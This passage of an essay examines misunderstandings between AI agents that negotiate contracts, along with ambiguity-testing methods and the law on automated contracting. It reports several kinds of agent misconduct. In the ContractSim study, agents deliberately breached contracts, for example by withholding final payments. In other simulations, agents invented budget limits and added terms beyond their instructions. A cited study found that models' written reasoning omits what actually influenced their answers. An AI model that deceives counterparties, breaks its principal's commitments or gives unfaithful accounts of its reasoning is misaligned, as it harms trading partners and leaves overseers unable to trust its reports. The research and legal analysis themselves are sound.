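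The predictions show whether the agents knew about a difference. If both agents expect agreement but their verdicts differ, they have a mutual misunderstanding. If the supplier's agent correctly predicts that the buyer's agent will disagree, it already knew about the difference, as the buyer did in *Hartog*. People made similar predictions in the insurance survey that Purushothama and colleagues used, estimating how many of 100 others would agree with them.

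### The nearest test of the idea

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) measure ambiguity by how much people disagree about what a text allows. They ask each rater whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits that case. The rater's judgment *x* is 1 for "permits", 0 for "prohibits" and ½ for "neither". The case scores 4x̄(1 − x̄), where x̄ is the average judgment over all raters, and the policy's score is the average over all cases.

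The score divides exactly into uncertainty within each rater and disagreement between raters. With two agents, it works out as follows.

| Judgments | Within the agents | Between the agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "permits" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One says "permits", one "prohibits" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both say "neither" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One says "permits", one "neither" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The total combines splits and shared gaps, so two negotiating agents should keep a separate column for each. They need to agree on a meaning after a split, but may only need to decide whether to add a clause after a shared gap.

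Dong and colleagues tested the measure on 20 policies about campus speech and 20 real controversies, with 30 people judging each policy. Scores from simulated raters correlated moderately with the human scores (0.48). Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was did much worse, even when the prompt told it to imagine people disagreeing about cases. An agent should therefore judge actual events under a draft instead of reporting that the draft looks clear. But the raters also brought their politics to the task, and none had negotiated the text.

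### How many events it takes

If the two readings differ on a fraction *q* of events, the chance that *n* randomly chosen events include at least one on which they differ is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

| Events on which the readings differ | Chance with 50 events | Chance with 150 events | Events needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 2% | 64% | 95% | 149 |
| 0.2% | 10% | 26% | 1,497 |

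These are the chances of finding a single difference. If a draft has three, each affecting a separate 2% of events, 150 random events will expose all three only about 86% of the time. The calculation also assumes that agents always notice when a difference affects an event, but real agents will sometimes miss it.

Two agents could judge 150 events for $1.50 to $4.50 at the price Majumdar and colleagues paid per verdict. But choosing events at random is a poor way to find rare differences. If a second ship named Peerless mattered in one voyage in a thousand, the agents would need to check about 3,000 random voyages for a 95% chance of finding one where it did.

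### Choosing events that separate two readings

An event chosen to satisfy one plausible reading and violate another is much more likely to expose a difference than a random event. If one in five chosen events exposes a difference, 14 of them are about as likely to reveal one as 150 random events when *q* is 2%. The one-in-five figure is invented, but the advantage doesn't depend on its exact value.

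Dong and colleagues used this approach to write test cases. They gave GPT-5 two policies on the same subject and asked for situations that would comply with one and break the other. An agent could do the same with two versions of a contract term, such as "dispatched by Friday" and "received by Friday". Because these events are chosen to expose disagreement, the fraction on which the agents disagree doesn't measure how often the difference would matter in trade. To estimate that, the agents need a random sample of events.

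Software can search systematically for events on which two readings of a text give different outcomes. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models each turn ten provisions of EU law into logical trees of conditions. For each provision, a model matched the conditions that the nine trees had in common. A solver, a program that searches for combinations of true and false values, then compared the trees in pairs and listed every combination for which the two trees gave different outcomes. A model then turned selected combinations into short stories that a lawyer could judge.

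The buyer reads "delivered by Friday" as requiring that the goods arrive by Friday (*R*), while the supplier reads it as requiring that they leave by Friday (*D*). The solver would look for cases where exactly one of *R* and *D* is true. *R* without *D* is impossible because goods can't arrive before they leave. The only other case is an order that leaves by Friday and arrives later.

In one story from Vernie and Grabmair's study, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. The models' trees split four to four on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits this. Four treated law enforcement as a sufficient exception, while the other four also required the police to have acquired the data lawfully. Published commentary on the Act contains a similar disagreement. Across the study, how much structure two trees shared had almost no relation to how many cases they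 disagreed on, with a correlation of 0.09. Two agents could likewise explain a draft agreement in similar ways and still judge many events differently.

Turning a contract into logic takes work and can introduce mistakes of its own. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, uses four questions that need only the text, here applied to the lamp order:

- **Scope:** does the clause cover the situation at all? The order might not mention lamps that break in transit.
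- **Boundary:** does it settle the edge? The driver might arrive at 11 p.m. on Friday and find the warehouse locked.
- **Composition:** do two clauses work together? The supplier might replace a returned lamp, which could start a new 30 days for the replacement.
- **Assumption:** does the clause rely on something unstated? "Units" might assume that both firms use the same catalogue.

Cao applied the questions to the rules of a simulated airline and a simulated shop and found 17 gaps before looking at what any agent had done. Under the airline's rules, for example, customers couldn't change a basic economy flight but could change its cabin. The rules didn't say whether a customer could upgrade the cabin first and then change the flight, and some agents allowed this while others refused. On tasks affected by such gaps, the same model's results also varied more from one attempt to the next.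 It would therefore make sense to have each agent judge the same event several times, since changing answers may be a sign of an ambiguous clause.

### Why two copies may miss a difference

Like any comparison between copies of one model, the check can't reveal a misreading that both agents share. If neither mandate mentions packs, both copies may take "units" to mean single lamps and record no difference, and the supplier's warehouse will then send 2,000 packs as usual.

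Vernie and Grabmair found the same limitation in their method. EU law treats a consumer contract term as not individually negotiated if the seller drafted it in advance, but a term can also qualify for other reasons. Two of the nine models treated advance drafting as the whole definition. Comparing their two versions revealed a different disagreement, but it couldn't reveal this mistake because both versions contained it.

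Running the check with several unrelated models may reveal more ways to read the words, but it can't show how a particular warehouse counts unless somebody tells one of the models. Each firm should therefore give its agent past orders and stock records, and ask someone who will carry out the deal about a few of the costliest events. A warehouse manager who sees "2,000 packs of ten arrive" can settle in seconds a difference in counting that two copies of the same model might never detect.

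### Contracts that leave choices open

A split verdict differs from a contract that leaves something undecided. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise account of open terms in ContractSim, a test in which a customer's agent and a supplier's agent negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over eleven weeks. The customer pays and the supplier cooks in alternate weeks. In the harder versions, ingredient prices change, food spoils and part of an order may never arrive.

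ContractSim treats a contract as a constraint on how both sides behave. A policy is a rule for what one side does in every situation, and τ is everything that happens over the eleven weeks. The function *C*(τ) equals 1 if τ satisfies the contract's terms and 0 if not. A pair of policies complies if *C*(τ) = 1 with probability at least 1 − ε. Sajja and colleagues set ε at 0.05, so the two sides must keep the contract at least 95% of the time despite bad luck.

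A contract *C* is under-specified if it doesn't determine a unique pair of policies. Events can also make its terms impossible to satisfy. Both problems can occur without a misunderstanding, which requires the agents to have different versions of *C*.

| Problem | In ContractSim's terms | Lamp order |
|---|---|---|
| Under-specification | One *C*, which several pairs of policies satisfy | The draft doesn't name a carrier, so the supplier can choose |
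| Impossible terms | One *C*, which nobody can satisfy in some situations | A flood closes every road to the warehouse until Saturday |
| Misunderstanding | Two versions of *C*, which disagree about some τ | The goods leave on Thursday and arrive on Monday |

ContractSim can't measure misunderstanding because a single model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, translates every agreement into one *C*. Sajja and colleagues checked the translations by hand and found no errors. This shows that the translations match the researchers' own reading of the contracts, but the customer's agent and the supplier's agent may still have read an agreement differently when they made it.

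### What agents negotiated, and why they broke it

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine combinations of customer and supplier, three times in each of six settings. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When uncertainty was high and the dishes were worth little to the customer, only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides. Seven did when uncertainty was high but the dishes were worth more. All nine did in the four settings with little or no uncertainty.

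The agents seldom added contingency clauses, which specify what happens if something goes wrong, unless Sajja and colleagues told them to. In ContractSim, a rollover clause moves a shortfall to the next delivery, a deduction clause lowers the next payment, and a substitution clause lets the supplier send other dishes of equal value. The best contracts with such clauses outperformed the best ones without them, but prompting agents to include them did little to make their contracts more complete or easier to keep. Adding more contingencies apparently isn't enough if the agents can't tell which ones matter.

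To study breach separately, Sajja and colleagues gave the agents 180 prepared contracts and a counterpart that kept its side. The agents broke the contract in 16 to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods.

These figures aren't evidence of misunderstanding. A preliminary, model-assisted analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate. One supplier running on Claude Opus 5 noticed that the remaining payments wouldn't cover its ingredients and decided that breaking the contract would cost less than keeping it. The breach rate stayed high when the contracts became easier to keep, but fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the agents were told not to break the contract first or were given incentives such as repeated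 dealings. That instruction probably wouldn't have helped so much if the agents had misread the terms.

Only 55.6% of the suppliers' breaches were deliberate. The others could have resulted from bad planning, bad luck or misreading, and the study doesn't separate these causes. A buyer who wants to know what caused a breach needs a record of how the supplier's agent read the contract beforehand, which sealed verdicts would provide.

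### Whether formal clauses help

If ordinary sentences allow several readings, the agents could instead write clauses that a program can interpret. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in CT-Bench, where two players cross a board of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the same colour for each square. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on some boards neither can finish without the other's help.

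In one version, a judge model turned the negotiated deal into a structured list of who would pay for which square. Both players had to accept the list, and software then enforced it. In the other version, the players' conversation served as the contract, and the judge reread it at every turn to decide whether it covered a move. On boards where the players needed each other, both finished in 79% of games with structured contracts, 46% with natural-language contracts, and 61% with no contract.

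Natural-language contracts did worse than no contract, but misreading doesn't seem to be the reason. Natural-language and structured contracts both covered about 2.6 of the four squares per game that players needed help with. Players had to arrange the rest during the game, and those with natural-language contracts accepted 0.7 further arrangements per game, compared with 1.4 for those with structured contracts. When players with natural-language contracts declined to trade, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with structured contracts. They apparently relied too heavily on contracts that didn't cover all the help they needed.

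Players with a structured contract also saw a written summary and had to approve it, while the others didn't, so part of the benefit may come from the extra confirmation rather than the structure. All the players were fairly old models playing copies of themselves, and one judge decided what each contract meant, so the results provide little evidence about two firms that read a contract differently.

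*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) takes formal clauses much further by having the parties write their contract in a mathematical language. The agent must attach to each action a proof that the action complies with the contract. A separate program, the Airlock, checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent can spend at most €2,000, may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. If the agent tries to book a hotel with no rating, it can't produce a valid proof, so the Airlock blocks the booking.

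The formula leaves no doubt about which actions it allows, but it can still differ from what the parties wanted. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates or destinations to match. The agent could prove that it had followed every clause and still leave the family with an unusable trip. Their own sample contract is similarly loose. It requires a booked hotel on each of three nights, and three different hotels would meet that goal.

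Even a single field can have two meanings. In a booking record, the same field might mean that the hotel issued a confirmation or that it is still holding the room. A proof about the record doesn't show which meaning the family that booked the room needs.

Ciliberto and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, "formalizer agents" that would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that comply but that nobody intended. The split-verdict check needs only a small change to work for a formal contract. The program determines whether each event complies, and each agent says whether its principal would accept it. If the program classes the mismatched flight and hotel as compliant and the family's agent rejects them, the contract needs another clause.

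### Asking before drafting

*Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis* (Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a client's meaning survives when a model turns a description into a smart contract, a program that holds and transfers money. Nobody can change the contract once it is running, so its writer has a strong reason to get it right the first time.

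The researchers started with 600 existing programs. A model wrote a description of about 140 words for each, as a client might, and other models wrote new programs from the descriptions. They then ran the same random transactions on the old and new programs and measured how often each pair behaved alike. A simulated client, GPT-5.4, could read the original program and answer questions about it.

In one set of 92 programs, the new versions matched the originals on 55.6% of steps when the writer had only the description. Answers to ten standard questions raised this to 76.0%, and a complete requirements document raised it to 91.0%. Across three families of models, the answers added 19 to 23 points. Checks and repairs after drafting added about one point at most. One automated security review lowered the match by 12.8 points, largely by removing required behaviour.

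In one case, the description of a program for managing funds didn't say who could pause it. The writer assumed that only the owner could, and the new program matched the original on 25% of steps. After the client explained that anyone could use every function, the match rose to 100%.

The later checks did badly partly because they worked from the same incomplete description. Goel and colleagues had a second model predict from the requirements how each program should behave. On a sample of steps where a new program's outcome differed from the original's, the second model's prediction matched the original only 31.6% of the time. It had usually made the same unstated assumptions as the model that wrote the new program, much as two copies of one model can share a misreading.

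The study concerns a client and a writer who both want the same program, so it isn't direct evidence about negotiators whose interests partly conflict. The client was also a model that could see the answer, whereas a real client may be unsure what it wants. Goel and colleagues haven't yet tested whether agents that use a smart contract understand it as its writer did. But the results suggest that the agents should ask each other questions before drafting and use the split-verdict check as a backup. That check has one advantage over those in the study, because each agent can draw on its own mandate and records as well as the text.

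The study also describes a way to choose which questions to ask. For each of ten questions, the researchers compared a program written with the client's answer to one written without it, and counted how often the two behaved differently. Ranking the questions by this count gave almost the same order as ranking them by their real benefit. The best three to five questions provided 60 to 75% of the total gain. The most useful ones were about who may do what, when an action must fail, what limits apply and whether anything is unusual. Before drafting, the buyer's agent could likewise work out how each possible answer would change its verdicts on a set of events, and start with the question whose answers would change the most verdicts.

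### Which differences to settle

No contract can cover everything that might happen. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to reduce disagreement about a rule: rewriting the rule or limiting how people may interpret it. Two agents could do the first by defining "delivered", for example, or the second by agreeing that the buyer's written delivery instructions decide any question about it.

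Both options take effort. A negotiator may have to consult its principal, reveal something about its plans or reopen the price, and a new clause can itself have two readings. A difference is worth settling if

*n* × *p* × *L* > *c*

where *n* is the number of orders, *p* is the chance that the difference matters in one order, *L* is the loss if it does, and *c* is the cost of settling it. Suppose *c* is $5. The other figures in the next table are also invented.

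| Difference | *p* | *L* | Expected loss, one order | Expected loss, 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lamps or packs | 100% | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Dispatched or received by Friday | 3% | $1,000 | $30 | $30,000 |
| Returns counted from dispatch or receipt | 1% | $50 | $0.50 | $500 |
| Who pays the postage on a returned lamp | 0.1% | $4 | $0.004 | $4 |

For a single order, only the quantity and the delivery date are worth discussing. If the firms expect 1,000 orders, the return period is also worth discussing, but the postage question still isn't worth $5.

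An agent also needs to write down anything unusual that its principal wants. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid negotiated terms in real contracts and asked readers to predict them from the rest of the text. Models chose the right term 88% of the time, compared with 59% for experienced lawyers and about half for members of the public. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. A firm that would be happy with the normal term can therefore leave a small gap with less risk, including from how a court would fill it. If the firm wants lamps returned in their original boxes and that is unusual in the trade, the draft should include that requirement.

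Dong and colleagues found no sign that vague wording wins wider support, although it can postpone an argument when two sides can't agree. In four online consultations about taxis and climate policy, ambiguous proposals were no better at attracting people from both camps. In a separate experiment, fewer people in discussion groups strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements. These results give an agent little reason to choose vague words just to close a deal, but firms negotiating a sale may behave differently.

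Leaving a point open is reasonable only if both sides know it is open. A supplier's agent that discovers the two meanings of "delivered" and keeps quiet risks a dispute that its principal may have to pay for. When neither side can define a standard well in advance, such as how deep a scratch makes a lamp defective, the draft can name a person or a fixed model whose decision both will accept. The two sides should test that person or model on a few borderline photographs before signing.

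When the uncertainty is about future events, a contingency clause is often enough. If only 1,950 lamps arrive, a rollover clause would add the missing 50 to the next delivery, while a deduction clause would reduce the buyer's next payment. A rollover wouldn't help much if the buyer needs all 2,000 for a sale on Saturday, so the buyer's agent should ask for a deduction or the right to buy the other 50 elsewhere. The agents should then check the new clause for different readings too, because "the next delivery" could mean the next scheduled one or an extra one sent at once.

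## What the law does when the two readings collide

Suppose the two agents never checked their draft. On Thursday the supplier sends 2,000 packs of ten lamps, which reach the buyer on Monday, two days after the sale it wanted them for. The buyer refuses them, saying it ordered 2,000 single lamps to arrive by Friday. The supplier says it sold 20,000 lamps to ship by Friday. If both are telling the truth about what their agents meant, a court has to decide whether they have a contract, whose reading governs it, and who pays if neither reading governs.

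### How an American court would proceed

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) is the American Law Institute's summary of the common law. It isn't a statute, but judges rely on it heavily. Sections 20 and 201 cover misunderstanding, and together they give a court this sequence:

1. Did both sides mean the same thing? If so, that meaning governs, even if an outsider would have read the words differently.
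2. If they meant different things, did only one side know, or have reason to know, what the other meant? If so, the other side's meaning governs.
3. If neither side had reason to know, or both did, is the difference material, meaning important to the bargain? If it is, there is no contract. If it isn't, the contract stands and the court can supply a reasonable term.

| Buyer had reason to know the supplier's reading | Supplier had reason to know the buyer's reading | Result for a material term |
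|---|---|---|
| No | No | No contract |
| Yes | No | The supplier's reading governs |
| No | Yes | The buyer's reading governs |
| Yes | Yes | No contract |

Knowing about the other side's reading counts for more than having reason to know about it, so a side that noticed the difference and kept quiet loses to a side that was only careless. The first row describes *Raffles*, if the buyers' account of the two ships was true.

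### What "chicken" meant

*Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960) shows how a judge looks for the meaning of a disputed word before deciding that it can't be settled. A Swiss buyer ordered frozen "chicken" in two sizes from a New York seller, and the larger birds turned out to be stewing hens. The buyer said "chicken" meant a young bird fit for broiling or frying, while the seller said it covered any chicken.

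The word "chicken" fitted both readings, so Judge Henry Friendly turned to the negotiations. The two sides had cabled each other mostly in German but had used the English word. The buyer said this was to avoid the German *Huhn*, which covers both old and young birds. But one of the seller's officers testified that he had asked what kind of chickens the buyer wanted, and that the buyer's agent had answered "any kind of chickens".

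The buyer also called witnesses to say that the trade used "chicken" for young birds. The seller was new to poultry, so the buyer had to prove either that the seller knew of this usage or that it was too well known to miss. One witness weakened the buyer's case because he wrote "broiler" in his own deals when he wanted a young bird. The price weakened it too, because the seller had charged 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when young ones of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, and the buyer couldn't have expected the seller to take a loss.

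Friendly ruled for the seller because the buyer, as plaintiff, had to prove the narrower meaning and hadn't. A year later, dissenting in another case, he wrote that he might have done better to find no contract and to leave the loss with the buyer because the seller had already acted on the deal.

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the loss therefore tends to stay with whoever has to sue. If the lamp buyer hasn't paid, the supplier must sue for the price and prove that "units" meant packs. If the buyer's agent paid when it placed the order, the buyer must sue to get the money back and prove that "units" meant single lamps.

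### The lamp order, step by step

Because lamps are goods, the Uniform Commercial Code applies as well. A court reads the express terms together with any course of performance, course of dealing and trade usage, and tries to make them consistent. If it can't, it gives them priority in that order.

| Source, strongest first | What it adds to the lamp order |
|---|---|
| Express terms | Nothing, because "units" and "delivered" fit both readings |
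| Course of performance | Nothing, because this is the first delivery |
| Course of dealing | Nothing, unless the two firms have traded before |
| Trade usage | An answer, if the trade has a single usage and both firms know it or should |
| The Code's default rules | No quantity, and a delivery rule that may favour the supplier |

Two of the five sources provide nothing for a first deal, and a third doesn't cover the quantity. Under the default delivery rule, which may surprise the buyer, a seller that has to send goods but hasn't promised to get them to a particular place normally meets its duty by handing them to a carrier in time. The buyer could reply that "delivered by Friday" promises arrival, but its agent never wrote down an address.

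These sources concern the firms, not their software. If the supplier filled ten orders for the buyer last year and then wiped its agent's memory, those orders still count as a course of dealing between the firms, even if their agents share no history. An agent that interprets "units" without access to its firm's old orders may therefore agree to something the firm never intended.

If trade usage doesn't settle the quantity, the outcome depends on which party had reason to know what the other meant, and the price could show that. If the order priced each unit at $2.50 and nobody sells ten lamps for that amount, the supplier should have realised that the buyer meant single lamps.

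An agent's training could also affect what it has reason to know. Under a comment to section 19 of the Restatement, a person of superior intelligence has reason to know whatever someone that intelligent would infer from the same information. If courts applied this to agents, a model trained on thousands of wholesale catalogues might have reason to know that a "unit" can be a pack. But the other side's model was probably trained on similar catalogues, and if each side had reason to know what the other meant, there is again no contract.

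The three possible outcomes divide the loss very differently. Suppose shipping the lamps there and back costs the supplier $2,000, and the buyer loses $3,000 of profit by missing its sale.

| Outcome on both quantity and delivery | Supplier bears | Buyer bears |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| The buyer's reading governs | $5,000 | Nothing |
| The supplier's reading governs | Nothing | $5,000, plus the supplier's lost profit |

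In the second row, the supplier pays for the missed sale only if it had reason to know about the sale when the agents made the deal. An agent that states its principal's purpose during the negotiation therefore makes a misunderstanding less likely and any resulting loss easier to recover.

### The same order under the UN sales convention

If the firms are in different countries that have joined the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), the convention applies unless they exclude it. It would cover the chicken contract today, since both Switzerland and the United States have joined.

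Under Article 8, a court interprets a party's statement according to what that party intended, if the other side knew the intent or could not have been unaware of it. Otherwise the court gives the statement the meaning that a reasonable person of the same kind as the other side would have understood in the circumstances. The court considers the negotiations, the parties' established practices, usages and later conduct. Article 9 binds the parties to usages they have agreed to and practices they have established between themselves. It also binds them to an international usage that they knew or ought to have known, if it is widely known and regularly observed in their trade.

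The reasonable-person test may not always produce an answer, because a court applies it separately to each side's statement. A reasonable wholesaler might understand the buyer's offer of "2,000 units" as an offer for packs, while a reasonable shop might understand the supplier's acceptance as a promise of single lamps. The offer and acceptance would then not match, and a court could reach a result close to *Raffles* by different reasoning. The practices and usages that might prevent this are the ones that strangers are least likely to share.

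### Rules written for automated contracts

The supplier might first argue that nobody at the firm agreed to anything. That argument will almost certainly fail, because section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every state has adopted, lets agents contract without human review. Hoffman cites the drafters' official comment that "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". He also warns that a principal ratifies an unauthorised deal if it later knowingly accepts the benefits, and that a firm whose systems accept goods and pay invoices automatically may struggle to plead ignorance.

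UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template for national legislation from the UN's trade law commission, applies the same principle internationally. Under Article 7, the firms can agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes each action to the person who used the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected.

Article 8, which countries can leave out, adds an exception. The other side can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This would help a firm whose agent offered lamps at a cent each to a buyer who spotted the error. It wouldn't help in a mutual misunderstanding, where neither side knows anything is wrong. The supplier expected its agent to accept an order for "2,000 units" and was wrong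 only about what the buyer meant.

According to UNCITRAL's *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), delegates discussed a rule for establishing a party's state of mind when a machine has acted for it. One suggestion was to look at how the party designed the system and the circumstances in which it deployed the system. The delegates dropped the rule because legal requirements vary too much, and left the matter to judges.

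The European Law Institute (ELI) adopted model rules in 2025 for consumers who use digital assistants to make contracts. *Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses that businesses can adopt without waiting for legislation. The May 2026 text is a working draft that the ELI had not yet approved. It gives firms several ways to release a party from an "unexpected outcome", some of which require prompt notice. One definition of that term covers any action that deviates from the parameters the user set.

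That definition would work badly for the lamp order. Under either reading, one firm could rightly say that the deal deviated from its instructions, the buyer if the order was for 20,000 lamps and the supplier if it was for 2,000. The clauses also require an earlier agreement between the firms, which strangers won't have unless both joined a platform that imposes one, a case the drafters provide for.

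All these rules attribute an agent's words to a firm, but they don't settle what the words mean. Similarly, a California statute in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. No court seems to have decided a case yet in which two language-model agents read the same term differently, so the closest decisions concern other kinds of software and mistakes.

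### When the software was deterministic

The most useful of these decisions is *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 ruling by Singapore's Court of Appeal. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off its outside price data. B2C2's trading program could no longer get enough data to calculate a price, so it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. It then sold ether to other customers at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

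Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 had known it. But the trades were automatic, and nobody at B2C2 was watching. The majority reasoned that the program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and had no knowledge of its own, so they asked what its programmer had known and believed from when he wrote it until the trades took place. He had set the price as a precaution, not to exploit other people's errors, so the trades stood and Quoine bore the loss. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

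*Agentic commerce*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, compares Quoine's dispute with B2C2 to a Canadian dispute from 2024. Quoine argued that B2C2's program was more than a tool so that the program's knowledge would count against B2C2. Air Canada tried to avoid honouring a refund its website chatbot had promised by arguing that the chatbot was a separate entity, but both companies' arguments failed.

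The majority's approach is harder to apply to language models. The person who set up the supplier's agent never chose a meaning for "units" in this order, and the same prompt might produce a different reading tomorrow. But if someone at the firm wrote "our stock system counts in packs of ten" in the system prompt, a court can still ask what that person knew. Lord Mance's test is easier to apply because it doesn't depend on how the software works. However, it helps only when an honest trader would have spotted the mistake, and an order for 2,000 units of lamps might not look odd to anyone.

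### Whether an agent's understanding matters

Some scholars think courts needn't ask what an agent understood. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that contract law has never treated intent as an inner mental state. Their main example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. On this view, an agent doesn't need a mind as long as it gives outward signs of assent that the law can attribute to a principal. A principal that gives its agent a broad mandate also bears the risk of how the agent uses it.

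Gervais and Nay support this with 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence. Every pair of agents reached agreement, typically in under half the rounds allowed. The agents wrote terms that were not in their instructions and made up budget limits to gain an advantage. Gervais and Nay conclude that this freedom strengthens the case for binding the principals. They measured, among other things, how fast the agents converged and how many new terms they wrote, but not whether both agents read those terms the same way. The experiment therefore supports their view that the principals should be bound, but it does not settle what the principals are bound to when their agents read a term differently.

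Hoffman makes a similar objection. Authority determines whether a firm is bound, but its obligations depend on how the contract is interpreted. When the words are ambiguous, courts sometimes ask what the parties understood, and may question the person who drafted the clause. Even *Lucy* has a subjective element, because the buyer also had to believe that the deal was real. If the evidence doesn't settle the meaning, judges look at who has the burden of proof, read the clause against the side that drafted it, or find that there was never an agreement.

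Hoffman's position is stronger in cases of misunderstanding, because sections 20 and 201 depend on what each side meant and had reason to know. If one reading is clearly more reasonable, outward signs decide the case and the firm with the other reading bears the loss, but they can't decide it if a reasonable person would find both readings equally natural.

Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, starts from the same doctrine and reaches the opposite conclusion. He imagines one language model offering 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepting. If only outward signs mattered, this would be an enforceable contract, which Toomey finds absurd. He argues that words no one meant may not mean anything, and that the usual reasons for enforcing promises, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who relied on a promise, concern beings with minds.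 He concludes that courts look at outward signs because they are good evidence of what people really agreed and guard against someone like the farm seller, who might lie about it afterwards.

Toomey would still enforce a deal if two people had agreed beforehand to accept whatever a model produced. Without such an agreement, the lamp order would fail, and each firm would bear its own losses. This is the same result as in *Raffles*, but the order would fail even if both agents had meant single lamps.

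In his May post, Hoffman accepts much of Toomey's theory but gives three reasons why it won't settle real cases. First, legislatures have already chosen to attribute an agent's acts to whoever deploys it. Second, real agents work for firms that authorised the agent but never saw the particular deal, a situation that fits neither of Toomey's categories. Third, there are good reasons to enforce such deals. Suppliers ship goods in reliance on them, and if "my agent did it" were a defence, firms would use agents more recklessly and disclaim whatever went wrong.

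### What an agent's records can prove

If understanding matters, lawyers will want to see the agent's logs. Hoffman distinguishes two kinds of record that a log might contain. A provenance record shows what happened. It lists the agent's instructions, its authority, the tools it used and the commitments it made, with times and signatures. He thinks the industry has nearly solved provenance. A fidelity record would be a trustworthy account of why the agent did what it did, and he doubts that one exists for most current models.

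An agent's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, even though it may look like a fidelity record. Hoffman cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which researchers planted hints that changed a model's answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, but Hoffman warns that incentives can also cause models to omit reasoning from the visible text, so newer models won't necessarily reveal more of it. Asking the agent after a dispute begins is worse, because it composes a new explanation each time. He contrasts this with testimony, which assumes that the witness has something fixed to remember.

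The problem is probably less serious for misunderstanding than for questions such as whether a firm acted in good faith. A court has to know which deliveries the supplier's agent would have counted as compliant with "2,000 units", not why the agent accepted that term. A note from before the deal that reads "2,000 packs" is useful evidence of that, even if it leaves out the agent's real reasons for accepting. It also counters the old suspicion about *Raffles* that a party had invented its reading after prices moved.

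A court could also rerun the same version of the agent with its original instructions, perhaps 100 times, and count how often it took "units" to mean packs. The count would measure how the agent tends to read the word, not what it remembers of the deal, and the test would work only if somebody had kept the model.

Hoffman drafts a contract clause that would keep most of this material out of court. It makes the signed order conclusive evidence of the terms. The parties agree that any explanation of why an agent accepted a term may not reflect the real reason, and they give up the right to use prompts, settings, logs or reasoning to interpret the agreement. The clause makes exceptions for fraud, disputes over whether the order is genuine or the agent had authority, certain defences that parties can't legally waive, and court orders.

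The clause would make litigation cheaper, but it goes further than his own distinction requires. It excludes the unreliable reasoning, but also the supplier's line about packs of ten, which is a plain fact about provenance. It could also exclude the sealed verdicts produced by a check of the draft, unless the firms attached them to the order. The side whose reading looks more natural on paper would usually gain at the expense of a side with an unusual but well-documented reading.

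If the two firms never had a contract because they misunderstood each other, they arguably never agreed to the clause either. A clause in an earlier framework agreement would avoid this problem, but agents that have never dealt with each other often won't have one.

### Asking a language model what the parties would have written

Another proposal is to let a language model supply the missing meaning. Arbel and Hoffman call this generative gap filling, and they tested it mostly on three real contracts: a rapper's booking agreement, an injured worker's fee agreement with a law firm, and a supply agreement for plastic bottles. Readers saw each contract without one clause, along with a dispute that the clause would settle, and chose among four outcomes. The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six models, each run 20 times.

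The models' success rate falls from 88% to 54% when they must also correctly answer a follow-up question about the details of the hidden clause. People got both questions right about 26% of the time. The bottle contract let the manufacturer charge for unwanted stock at current prices or at the cost of materials and storage. In 84 runs, the model correctly answered that the buyer had to pay, but it never went on to give the right price. In nearly all of those runs, it chose the price printed elsewhere in the contract.

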